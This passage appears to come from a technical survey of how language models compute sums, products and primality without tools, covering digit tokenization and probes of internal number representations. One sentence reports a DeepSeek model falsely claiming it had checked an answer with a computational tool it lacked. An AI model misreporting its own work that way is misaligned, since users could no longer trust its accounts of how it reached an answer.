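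This account also implies that a reasoner whose estimate is 1.98, and who knows how unreliable such estimates are, should give a probability of about 66% to the digit that goes with a carry of 1 and 34% to the next digit up, rather than 99% to either.

Larger models make the same kind of mistake. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. They counted cases in which a model carried from a column that added up to 9, or failed to carry from one that added up to 10. In both cases, what Wen and colleagues call the carry potential is within 0.1 of a whole number.

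Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were of this kind. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often added the numbers as if one had been shifted by a few places, which may be related to how tokens group digits. Together, the two kinds made up 87.9% of Claude's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini's.

### Why the carry account fails for multiplication

Long multiplication also ends in adding columns, so noisy quantisation predicts a likely error in 437 × 286. From left to right, the columns of partial products add up to 8, 38, 62, 74 and 42. The carry potential for the thousands digit is 6.2 + 0.74 + 0.042, or 6.982, so the correct carry is 6. An overestimate of 0.018 would make it 7 and change the answer from 124,982 to 125,982. With the same random error as in addition, this would happen more than a third of the time.

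Bolton and colleagues looked for this pattern in Qwen3.5-2B's answers to the two-digit problems and did not find it. The best-fitting version of the account had an R² of −1.74, so it predicted the error rates much worse than a flat line would.

They point to two ways multiplication differs from addition. The model must compute the partial products before adding them, so a digit can be wrong even if every carry is right. The carries are also much larger. When three numbers are added, the carry potential stays below 3, but for 99 × 99 it reaches 17. A random error that grew with the size of the total might fit better than the constant one they tested.

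The comparison has a weakness, because the two studies used different models. Nobody has shown that Qwen3.5-2B's own addition errors fit the account.

Carries still affect accuracy in multiplication. In nearly every size of problem, accuracy was highest for products with no carries, such as 40 × 22, and lowest for those with more than two, such as 99 × 55. In the two highest places, most of the model's wrong digits were off by one (64% in the ten-thousands place and 85% in the hundred-thousands place).

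Bolton and colleagues attribute these top-digit errors to carries, but a good estimate of the answer's size would also produce them. An estimate within about 1% of the correct product can get a leading digit wrong only when the product is close to a boundary, as 129,900 is to 130,000, and the digit is then usually off by one. Errors in the tens digit don't have this ambiguity, because an estimate that is off by hundreds gives no information about that digit.

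The digit-sum rule would expose either kind of error, because changing one digit by 1, or by 2, 4, 6 or 8, always changes the residue modulo 9. A model that used the rule as it wrote its last few digits would avoid many of these errors, so they are some evidence that small models do not use it.

### A remainder larger than the divisor

A model can also give an answer that is close to the correct one but mathematically impossible. The forum post *Does 1025 modulo 57 equal 59?* reports that GPT-4.1, when asked for the remainder with no working, gave a 53% probability to 59 and 46% to 58. The correct answer is 56, which is the largest possible remainder after division by 57.

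The test covered every number from 970 to 1,025. The model was more accurate on the lower numbers, and its most probable answer was usually within 3 of the correct remainder. For 1,018, where the correct remainder is 49, it assigned a probability of 60% to 52 and 40% to 53.

The top answers for 1,018 and 1,025 are both what remains after subtracting 966 instead of the correct 969, which is 17 × 57. The model may have used the right number of 57s but got their total slightly wrong, though two cases are too few to establish this. A small model, Gemma-2-2B, made a similar mistake with 15 modulo 7. Its top answer was 8, which is what remains after subtracting 7 once instead of twice, and the correct answer, 1, came second.

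One commenter compared GPT-4.1's reply to a person's hurried guess and expected the model to notice the mistake if it could write out its reasoning. The author replied that a person in a hurry would still guess a number between 0 and 56.

The log score supports the author. On this question, a reasoner that knew only the rule and gave each of the 57 possible remainders the same probability would have a penalty of 4.04. GPT-4.1 had a good sense of size but ignored the rule. It left about 1% for all answers other than 58 and 59, so its penalty was higher, at about 4.6 or more.

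### Multiplication without tools in 2026

Current models can multiply much larger numbers if they write out the steps. *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test, gives models seven multiplication problems, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, five times each. In the June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, and Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34.

*Are LLMs any good at mental math*, the author's account of the 2025 run, includes long written calculations by several models, so these are traced answers despite the name. One DeepSeek model reported checking its result with a "reliable computational tool" that it did not have.

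The improvement on the hardest product is also uncertain. The testing software marked every model wrong on it in May 2025, but the software had rounded the expected answer, so some of those replies may have been correct. The author fixed the rounding in 2026 but did not retest the older models.

Answering directly is a harder test. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 products of two four-digit numbers, with reasoning turned off and ten solved examples in the prompt. The table shows some of the results.

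| Model | Four-digit products right, direct answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% |

In Qiu and colleagues' 2024 test, GPT-4 got 6% of such products right. The new figures are not a reliable ranking, because the new study's researchers ran the models through outside providers whose settings they could not control. When they ran Qwen3.5-397B themselves, it scored 90.6%.

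A tester can estimate how hard a multiplication will be for a model by multiplying the total number of digits in the two numbers by the number of nonzero digits (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak 2026, *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*). This gives 16 for 47 × 36, 36 for 437 × 286 and 100 for two five-digit numbers without zeros. In the paper's tests of Gemini, Qwen, OpenAI and xAI models, accuracy fell sharply as this figure rose and was often close to zero above 100. Trailing zeros make a multiplication much easier, and the figure for 400 × 200 is only 12.

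Newer models may be better still at direct answers. A September 2026 post, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on questions that require several linked facts, with no written reasoning. One question required the model to find the last capital city the Danube flows through, the inventor its airport is named after, the number of letters in his surname and the element with that atomic number. Astra was right in 70% of 50 attempts and Sol in none.

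The post doesn't test multiplication, but it suggests that Astra can carry out more steps in sequence before it answers, possibly because it passes its activations through some of its layers more than once. For such a model, four- or five-digit products may no longer leave any uncertainty to measure. The tester should first find the length at which the model's direct answers start to fail, then study the digits of products that long.

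## Checking whether number tokens drive the answer

Whether a number is prime does not depend on how it is written. But a language model receives the number as tokens, which depend on how the user wrote it and how the model's tokenizer splits text. If the model's credence that the number is prime changes when only the tokens change, the model is reacting to a surface cue.

### How tokenizers split a number

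Older tokenizers gave tokens to whatever strings were common in text. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) points out that 710 might get its own token while 711 did not. *Right to Left Integer Tokenization* (2024) reports that most models since GPT-3.5 use one of two more regular schemes. Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models use one digit per token. GPT-4o and Llama 3 use up to three, grouped from the left. Grouping from the right would put the breaks where English puts commas. The table shows 8302080 under each scheme.

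| Scheme | Tokens | Place value | Last digit | Digit sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 8, 3, 0, 2, 0, 8, 0 | Found by counting the digits that follow | Always a separate token | Found by adding the tokens |
| Threes from the left | 830, 208, 0 | Changes with the number's length | Separate here, but part of a larger token in 8- and 9-digit numbers | Requires the digit sum of each token |
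| Threes from the right | 8, 302, 080 | Found by counting the tokens that follow | Always inside a three-digit token | Requires the digit sum of each token |

When a tokenizer groups digits from the left, adding one digit to the end of 8302080 changes the value of the token 830 from 8.3 million to 83 million. *IGC* (2025) notes that a model therefore needs the length of the whole number to work out which token holds the units or the tens, which makes place value harder to learn.

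The digits of 8302080 add up to 21, so the number is divisible by 3. A model that processes three digits at once can use this check only if it has learned something about the digit sum of each of its 1,000 three-digit tokens. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that simple probes of such tokens mostly failed to recover the remainder when the number is divided by 3 or 9.

Grouping digits from the right makes it easier to check a different property, divisibility by 7, 11 and 13. Because 7 × 11 × 13 is 1,001, alternately adding and subtracting the three-digit groups, starting from the right, gives a number with the same remainders when divided by these primes. For 8302080, this gives 80 − 302 + 8 = −214, which is not divisible by any of the three, so 8302080 is not either. It is unknown whether any model uses this shortcut.

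### Changing the split

To test for an effect of tokens, the tester asks about the same number in several forms, in separate conversations with tools and written steps off, and records the credence each time. For a model that groups from the left, the forms could be:

| Written form | Digit groups the model reads |
|---|---|
| 8302080 | 830, 208, 0 |
| 830#208#0 | 830, 208, 0 |
| 8#302#080 | 8, 302, 080 |
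| 8 3 0 2 0 8 0 | Seven single digits |

The most useful comparison is between the two forms with hash signs. They have the same digits and the same number of separators and tokens, so the model can do the same amount of computation on each. Comparing the plain number with 830#208#0 shows how much the separators affect the answer. The prompt should explain that the hash signs only separate digits.

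A model might give a number a 5% chance of being prime in one form and 15% in the other. Over many numbers, such shifts may cancel out, so the tester should average their sizes and ignore their direction. Rewording the question without changing the number gives a baseline for comparison.

The tester should also compare log scores between groupings. If the score improves under one grouping, the model may be making a check, such as division by 3, that the other obstructed. If the credences change but the score does not improve, the new tokens changed the answer without helping the model calculate.

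Twelve-digit numbers make a good control because they split into the same four groups of three from either end, so commas change only their appearance. A thirteen-digit number splits into different tokens depending on which end the grouping starts from. A model that tokenizes each digit separately provides another control, because commas add tokens without regrouping the digits.

### Grouping from the left or the right

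The best-known evidence on digit grouping comes from models that are now obsolete. Singh and Strouse asked the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to add numbers of seven to nine digits, after showing them eight solved examples. Adding commas, which forced the digits to be grouped from the right, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well as commas in the same places, so the familiarity of commas in long numbers is unlikely to explain the improvement. The longer input is also an unlikely explanation, because separators that kept the digits grouped from the left often lowered accuracy, and padding the prompt with extra spaces did not produce the gain.

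Nearly all of the difference came from sums longer than both of the numbers added. GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of these right with the left grouping. When it was wrong, it almost always had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. One of the paper's examples suggests why:

- The sum 8302080 + 3529456 is 11831536, which splits into 118, 315 and 36.
- The first tokens of the two numbers, 830 and 352, add up to 1,183 with the carry.
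- The first token of the answer has room only for 118, so the 3 must go at the start of the next token.

This explanation is a conjecture, since Singh and Strouse did not examine the model's internal calculations. They found that accuracy recovered when the model first rewrote the problem with commas. Grouping may therefore matter less for traced answers, where a model can add the commas itself.

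With an open model, a tester can change how text is split into tokens without changing the text. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers. Grouping the digits from the right raised accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%, even though the model was trained on digits grouped from the left.

They also measured how much unfamiliar tokens hurt performance. On 20 general benchmarks, the same model kept 87.7% of its usual performance with random splits and 79.4% with all the text split into single characters. A drop in accuracy after changing the split is therefore weak evidence about numbers in particular. An improvement is stronger evidence, because unfamiliar tokens would be expected to lower accuracy.

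This confound is worse in base models. Zheng and colleagues found that base models given single-character tokens produced garbled text, apparently because they processed the input as text full of misspellings and produced more of them. Base models also tend to give the best-calibrated direct answers, so a tester who wants their credences should keep the ordinary tokens for everything except the number.

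The benefit of regrouping may not extend to primes. Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* reports that grouping from the right raised Llama 3 8B's average accuracy on addition from 69.9% to 79.1% but made no significant difference to subtraction, multiplication or division. Forcing the model to read single digits made its additions fail after a few digits.

### Other scripts and formats

Writing numbers in a different script changes much more than how they are split into tokens. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) wrote 336 arithmetic problems in 20 scripts besides the ordinary digits 0 to 9. On average, the accuracy of four large models fell by about 66% to 87%. The models could usually read the digits, since they correctly converted 77% to 92% of test numbers into ordinary digits. But the prompts also asked for answers in the same script, so part of the drop may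 come from difficulty writing the digits.

Reddy and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the effect of token count from that of script. Each additional token per digit reduced the odds of a correct answer by about 18%. After adjusting for token count, Perso-Arabic digits still reduced the odds by 72% and Chinese digits by 97%. If a model's credence shifts when the script changes, the script's rarity is therefore a more likely cause than the number of tokens.

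Punctuation affected accuracy even with ordinary digits. Accuracy was highest with American punctuation, as in 922,436.38, and lowest when the comma and point were swapped, as in 922.436,38. Reddy and colleagues found that groups of digits separated by points in training text are often internet addresses, which aren't used in arithmetic. Two solved examples in the unfamiliar format raised accuracy by 20% to 60%, so a tester who uses separators should include solved examples.

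Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse than the other large models on formatted numbers. It was the only one known to tokenize each digit separately, so the separators cannot have regrouped its digits. The longer input or differences in training may have contributed to its worse performance.

### Spelling and digit count

The way a number is written can also influence a model. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with the difference between the numbers' logarithms and with edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one string into the other. For example, 331 is closer to 357 in value but closer to 231 in edit distance.

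The numerical measure alone explained about 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone about 21%, and the two together 73%. When the prompt marked the numbers as integers, edit distance still explained about 16%, so telling a model to treat digits as a number weakens the influence of string similarity but does not remove it. The same influence may be why the model gave the prime 10463 the factors of 10403.

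Marjieh and colleagues write that they chose numbers below 1,000 because each is a single token in all six models. That may not hold for Mixtral, since Mistral's models normally read numbers one digit at a time. In models such as Llama 3.1, where each of these numbers is one token, how numbers are split into tokens cannot explain the result. Such a model receives 331 and 231 as two unrelated tokens, so it must have learned from text that their spellings are alike. Changing the split would therefore not reveal every effect of spelling. A tester can look for the remaining effects by comparing numbers that differ in one digit from a well-known prime with numbers that do not, matched for size and small factors.

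The number of digits affects a model's activations separately from the number's size. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, measured the distances between the activations for different numbers in six models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters. Numbers on opposite sides of 10, such as 8 and 12, were further apart than their logarithms would predict. Whether a pair straddled 10 explained a further 5% to 27% of the variation in distance. There was no effect at 15, and the effect at 100 was 3.9 to 12.7 times as large as at 10.

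The jump can occur without a change in the number of tokens. Most of the models use more tokens for 10 than for 9, but Llama 3 has one token for each number up to 999. It still showed the effect at both boundaries, with the largest increase between 10 and 100.

The distortion had little effect on the models' judgements. When Cacioli asked which of two numbers was larger, four of the models were right at least 99.9% of the time. Llama 3 was only slightly more confident about pairs that straddled a boundary. Its average log-odds correspond to probabilities of about 99.98% for those pairs and 99.96% for the others. The effect might be larger on harder questions.

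To check this for primes, a tester could compare a model's credences for random odd numbers from 900 billion to 999 billion with those for odd numbers from 1 trillion to 1.1 trillion. The target credence is 7.2% in both ranges, so a clear jump in the model's credence would suggest that it is reacting to the thirteenth digit or the leading 1. Comparing numbers from 1.9 trillion to 2 trillion with numbers from 2 trillion to 2.1 trillion would show how much changing the leading digit matters by itself.

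### Tokens as training targets

The tokenizer also determines what a model learns to write. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, argue that researchers overlook this when they treat tokenization as only a matter of input. To answer 347 + 231, a model with single-digit tokens makes three predictions, each among ten digits, and training penalises each one separately. A model with three-digit tokens must choose 578 from a thousand possibilities in one forward pass. If it answers 579, the penalty does not reflect the two correct digits.

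To separate the effects of input and output, Baeumel and colleagues trained small transformers on three-digit additions, with the digits reversed so that carries moved in the same order as the digits were written. The table gives the average accuracy of each network's five most accurate saved versions.

| Input | Output | Sums right |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 100% |
| Whole numbers | Single digits | 98.6% |
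| Single digits | Whole numbers | 98.9% |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85.3% |

They conclude that the output scheme drives the difference and that the input scheme hardly matters. These figures support only part of that, because with whole-number output, switching the input to single digits raised accuracy from 85.3% to 98.9%. The training evidence is stronger, since the networks that wrote single digits learned faster and more reliably. But selecting the best saved versions leaves out the failures, and nobody has run the experiment on a large language model.

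The argument is still a good reason to be cautious when comparing model families. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning and found that only 11 mentioned how the models split numbers, while 83 compared models that split them differently without mentioning it. A gap between Qwen and Llama in such a paper may partly reflect the different tasks they trained on.

The tokenization scheme also affects how much computation goes into an answer. A model with single-digit tokens makes six forward passes to write a six-digit product, while a model with three-digit tokens makes two. Questions about primes avoid this difference, because every model can answer "Yes" or "No" in one pass. When the answer is a number, the tester should compare the probabilities that the models give to the whole number, because a single token covers one digit in one model and three in the other.

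### Proposed remedies

Several proposals would give the model more information about a number's size. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) describes a method that puts an extra token before each number and computes that token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model) from the number's value. When the model writes a number, it has to predict this embedding first. The method beat ordinary tokens on arithmetic and comparisons with numbers of up to seven digits, but it doubled the computation needed for training. The tests left out tasks about individual digits, so they give little indication of whether the method would help with primes. For example, 8,302,080 and 8,302,081 are almost equal in size but have different factors.

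*A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (Chetverina, 2026) proposes labeling each group of digits with its magnitude, so that 8302080 becomes 8m, 302k and 080. This would fix the problem of place value, but the last digit would remain inside a larger token. The paper reports no experiments.

Giving each digit its own token is the simplest remedy, and some controlled comparisons favour it. Hugging Face trained models of about 1.45 billion parameters that differed mainly in their tokenizers. On three-digit arithmetic, the single-digit model got 26% right, compared with 11% for the model that grouped digits from the right and 7% for the one that grouped them from the left. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) also found that single digits worked best among the schemes that use several tokens per number, though they needed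 the most tokens. A scheme that encodes a whole number as one token did better when small models were trained on many tasks at once.

*Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?*, however, compared a standard tokenizer with controlled digit groups, special number encodings and models that process raw bytes, and found that none of these alternatives offered a better combination of arithmetic and general language ability. Training can also matter more than how numbers are split into tokens. *Tokenization and the Arithmetic Cliff* tested two small models that both split numbers into single digits on the same three-digit arithmetic problems. Qwen2.5-0.5B got 90% right, while SmolLM2-1.7B, which has more than three times as many parameters, got none right.

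## Looking inside the model for what it knows about a number

A model converts a token such as 37 into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers with no obvious connection to 37. Researchers have searched embeddings and the activations of later layers for a number's size, last digit and residues. The residues matter most for primality. A model that checks whether 3 divides a number must compute something equivalent to the residue modulo 3, and a probe may be able to find it.

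### A number as points on circles

A clock with only an hour hand shows a number modulo 12. Similarly, for any period T, a number n can be placed on a circle at an angle of 360° × n/T, with coordinates cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T). Numbers that differ by a multiple of T share a point, so the point gives only the residue of n modulo T.

On the circle with period 10, adding 1 to n turns the point by 36°. The number 37 therefore lies at 252°, with coordinates (−0.309, −0.951). The numbers 7, 17 and 27 lie at the same point, so this position shows that the last digit is 7. On the circle with period 100, the number 37 lies at 133.2°, which gives its last two digits. A separate component that grows steadily with n distinguishes 37 from 137.

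The circle with period 100 would be enough to identify any number below 100 if a model could read it exactly. But consecutive numbers such as 36, 37 and 38 are only 3.6° apart there, so a model could confuse them if it made a small error. On the circle with period 2, 37 is on the opposite side from both neighbours. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, suggests that models keep the circles with shorter periods for this reason.

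Adding two numbers means adding their angles, or rotating one point by the angle of the other:

| Period | 37 | 48 | Their sum, 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° |
| 100 | 133.2° | 172.8° | 306° |

On the circle with period 10, 252° + 288° is 540°, a full turn plus 180°, which is the position of 5. A full turn returns to the same point, so this circle needs no carry. A network that stores only the coordinates can rotate a point with the identity cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and a similar one for the sine. For these two numbers, the cosine identity gives (−0.309)(0.309) − (−0.951)(−0.951) = −1, the cosine of 180°.

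### The helix

A point that circles while rising along a line traces a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that language models store numbers on a generalised helix, which combines one line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Nine values describe each number's position on this helix, one for the line and two for each circle.

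The researchers tested the idea on GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. They used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another, to find out whether the models use the helix, because a good fit would show only that the activations resemble one. For example, they could run GPT-J on 12 + 48 but replace the activation for 12 with the helix's version of 37. If the model adds with the helix, the score it gives to 85, the sum of 37 and 48, should rise.

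In GPT-J, copying the whole activation raised the score of the correct answer by 8.34 at the most effective layer. The helix alone raised it by 7.21, the circles without the line by 6.83, and a polynomial with the same number of terms by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so having nine terms is not enough for a curve to raise the score. Removing the helix from the activations was about as damaging as removing the activations entirely.

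Kantamneni and Tegmark then followed the calculation through GPT-J's layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two numbers to the final token. Feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. The researchers could not isolate the step that rotates the points, so the model's use of the trigonometric identity remains a hypothesis. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other two models.

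The helix was less successful on other tasks. When the task was to divide by 5 and discard the remainder, it did no better than the polynomial. When the task was to tell whether a number is odd or even, the helix raised the score by 1.11, but the polynomial, which has no repeating part, raised it by 0.88. This is therefore weak evidence that GPT-J uses the circle with period 2 to judge parity.

*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) introduces a probe based on waves of this kind. In most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models tested, it identified numbers from 0 to 999 almost perfectly from their embeddings, including numbers the probe had not been trained on. Earlier probes that looked for a straight line were much less accurate.

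In the smallest Llama model, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. Adjusting the embeddings of those four numbers to fit the wave pattern cut the error rate on additions involving them from 17.6% to 13.0%. This supports the idea that the pattern helps the model add, though the experiment covered only four tokens. OLMo 2 32B got only 0.05% of additions wrong even though the probe did badly on its embeddings, so good addition does not require the wave pattern.

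### Rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 found two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the answer by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

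To find these routes, the researchers built a substitute for parts of the model from components that are easier to interpret. The substitute is imperfect, so its diagram of the calculation is a hypothesis until an experiment on the model itself confirms it. In one such experiment, the model had to supply the year for a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The correct year was 1995, which is 1959 plus 36, and the component for adding 6 and 9 was active. When the researchers replaced it with the component for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

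This experiment is stronger evidence for the last-digit route than a correlation could be, and shows that the model uses the same component outside arithmetic problems. The two routes resemble parts of the helix. The last digit corresponds to the circle with period 10, and the rough size corresponds to the line or a large circle.

When asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Asking a model afterwards therefore won't show a tester how it reached a direct answer.

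### Many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) offer a rival account, in which models combine many simple rules instead of following a single method. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four models, mainly Llama-3-8B. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer is between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to the range of one input, its remainder when divided by a particular number, or a pattern in its digits. Each raises the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the most likely answer.

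About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. The researchers classified 91% of these neurons by type of rule. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems that matched the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and usually fell less on other problems. Switching off the neurons that matched a particular problem also did much more harm than switching off the same number of neurons for unrelated rules.

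These experiments show that the neurons matter and that their effects are specific. They are weaker evidence that the neurons form a coherent method, because the researchers chose the types of rule by looking for patterns that people can recognise. A neuron that responds to even numbers is a small rule in this account, but it could equally be responding to the circle with period 2. The range from 150 to 180 fits separate rules better, since a few circles cannot easily describe it.

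Small rules would explain why a model's confidence in an answer varies by degrees. Nikankin and colleagues found that problems Llama got wrong matched more rules than those it got right, contrary to their expectation, but the rules gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. Kadlčík and colleagues found that two small models tended to give their chosen answer a lower probability when it was wrong. Token probabilities for direct arithmetic answers may therefore carry some information about reliability, at least before post-training distorts them.

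### Base-10 addition for months and hours

Researchers can use months, weekdays and hours to test whether a model calculates with the circles a probe can find. Earlier research found the months arranged in a circle inside language models. An obvious way to find the month six months after August would be to move halfway round that circle.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B instead treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. The circle of months is present at the word "August". At the final token, where the model adds the numbers, the sum was present by layer 18, but probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

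The researchers confirmed this by copying the part of the activation that holds the sum from one kind of question to another. When they copied it from 6 + 8 to a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied it from a question about months to an addition, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never named a month. Month questions with sums of 9 and 21 both have the answer September, but copying from them produced different numbers, so the model had not yet reduced the sum modulo 12 at that point.

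Many errors arise in that reduction. Llama got every month right when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% when it was larger. In 63% of the cases where it gave the wrong month, copying the sum into an addition showed that it had added correctly.

Most of layer 18's contribution to these sums comes from 28 neurons. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer's feed-forward block cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group's outputs add up to a point on the circle for its period.

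This helps to reconcile the two accounts of arithmetic. Each neuron follows a rule, such as responding when one number is a multiple of 5, and together the neurons in a group find the sum modulo that group's period. The finding applies to only one layer of one model, and Feucht and colleagues did not study how Llama converts 14 to February.

When they switched off only the two neurons with period 2, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. This is direct evidence that Llama uses parity in addition, and a similar mechanism could explain why wrong digits in Qwen's products usually had the right parity.

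### Peaks and readable residues

Many studies of circles begin by putting the embeddings of numbers in numerical order and applying a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a sequence repeats at each period. Researchers then look for peaks. *Convergent Evolution* found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system it examined, including modern language models and older word embeddings. These peaks can appear without any learning of arithmetic, since they also show up in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text, probably because people write round numbers more often than others.

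To see whether the peaks reflect usable residues, the researchers trained models with about 300 million parameters on the same ten billion tokens. They then trained linear probes to read the residue of each number from 0 to 999 from its embedding, and scored the probes on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For a transformer, the probes scored 96 for modulo 2 and 85 for modulo 10, which correspond to accuracies of 98% and 87%. For an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, the probes did no better than chance, even though its peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

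A peak measures how far apart the average embeddings of the residue groups are. If there is no peak at period 10, numbers ending in 7 have the same average embedding as numbers ending in 8, and logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, cannot separate them. The probe therefore needs a peak, but a peak is not enough, because the numbers within each group may be spread so widely that the groups overlap even when their averages are far apart.

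The paper proves this with an artificial embedding that places each number on a line. Its position is A times the last digit plus B times the number formed by the other digits. Suppose A is 5:

- If B is 0.03, 37 is at 35.09. All numbers up to 999 that end in 7 lie between 35 and 38, and those that end in 8 start at 40, so a probe can separate them perfectly.
- If B is 50, 37 is at 185 and 38 is at 190. Numbers ending in 7 are now spread from 35 to 4,985, with every other last digit in between. A linear probe can divide the line into at most ten intervals, so it can be right at most 10.9% of the time.

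The peak at period 10 is equally large in both cases, because it depends only on A. The LSTM's embeddings had a similar fault. Adding residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, raised the LSTM's scores to 85 for modulo 2 and 39 for modulo 10.

However, a low probe score doesn't prove that a residue is missing. The transformer scored only 64 for modulo 5, which means the probe was right 71% of the time. But a number's residue modulo 10 determines its residue modulo 5, so converting the modulo 10 probe's answers would give the right residue at least 87% of the time. The linear probe for modulo 5 does worse because it has to put numbers ending in 2 and 7 into a single region.

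Further experiments showed that the readable residues depend on both the words around a number and the other numbers nearby. Replacing every number in the training text with a random one, drawn with the same overall frequencies, preserved the peaks but reduced the probes to chance performance. Keeping runs of numbers intact but moving them to unrelated text cut the transformer's score for modulo 10 from 85 to 29. The score was 45 when the model saw numbers in their original text but could not relate one number to another.

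Training on arithmetic can also teach a network to represent residues. In networks that learned nine-digit addition with three-digit tokens, residues modulo 2, 5 and 10 could be read almost perfectly. Each token of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, and the only prime factors of 1,000 are 2 and 5. With six-digit addition in base 15, the readable residues were modulo 3, 5 and 15. The number base thus influences which residues a network learns, and base 10 does little to encourage learning those modulo 3 or 7.

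### The residues needed for primes

A number is divisible by a prime p exactly when its point on the circle with period p is at 0°. The hand-built network that finds factors uses this fact. The circles that researchers have found in ordinary models are less useful for finding factors because their periods, such as 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, have no prime factors other than 2 and 5. For example, a number's points on these circles can be enough to identify it as 51 without showing that it is 3 × 17.

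Goodfire compares the circles to a residue number system, which stores a number as its remainders when divided by several moduli. The moduli normally have no common factors. If they were 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, the remainders would immediately show whether any of those primes divided the number.

The embeddings may hold other residues that addition doesn't use. *Convergent Evolution* tested eight pretrained models on numbers that have their own token. The table shows agreement above chance for seven of them. A negative score means slightly worse than guessing.

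| Model | Modulo 2 | Modulo 3 | Modulo 5 | Modulo 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.8 | −10.4 | 98.4 | −12.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100.0 | 34.3 | 99.7 | −7.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100.0 | 73.7 | 99.9 | −10.1 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 100.0 | 48.5 | 100.0 | −8.1 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | −10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 84.4 |

Residues modulo 2 and 5 were easy to read in every model. Residues modulo 3 ranged from unreadable to almost perfectly readable, and size alone does not explain the difference, since they were much easier to read in Mamba-2.8B than in the larger Falcon-Mamba-7B. Residues modulo 7 were readable only in DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest model.

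These results cover numbers below 1,000, where a model could memorise which are prime. For numbers up to 999,999, the researchers probed the activation at the last token, halfway through seven of the models. Residues modulo 2, 5 and 10 were again easy to read, but they depend only on the last digit, which is always in that token. Probes for residues modulo 7, which depend on every digit, did no better than chance in any of the seven models. The test did not include DeepSeek-V3, and the paper gives no results for modulo 3 on these longer numbers, or for modulo 11 or any larger prime on numbers of any length.

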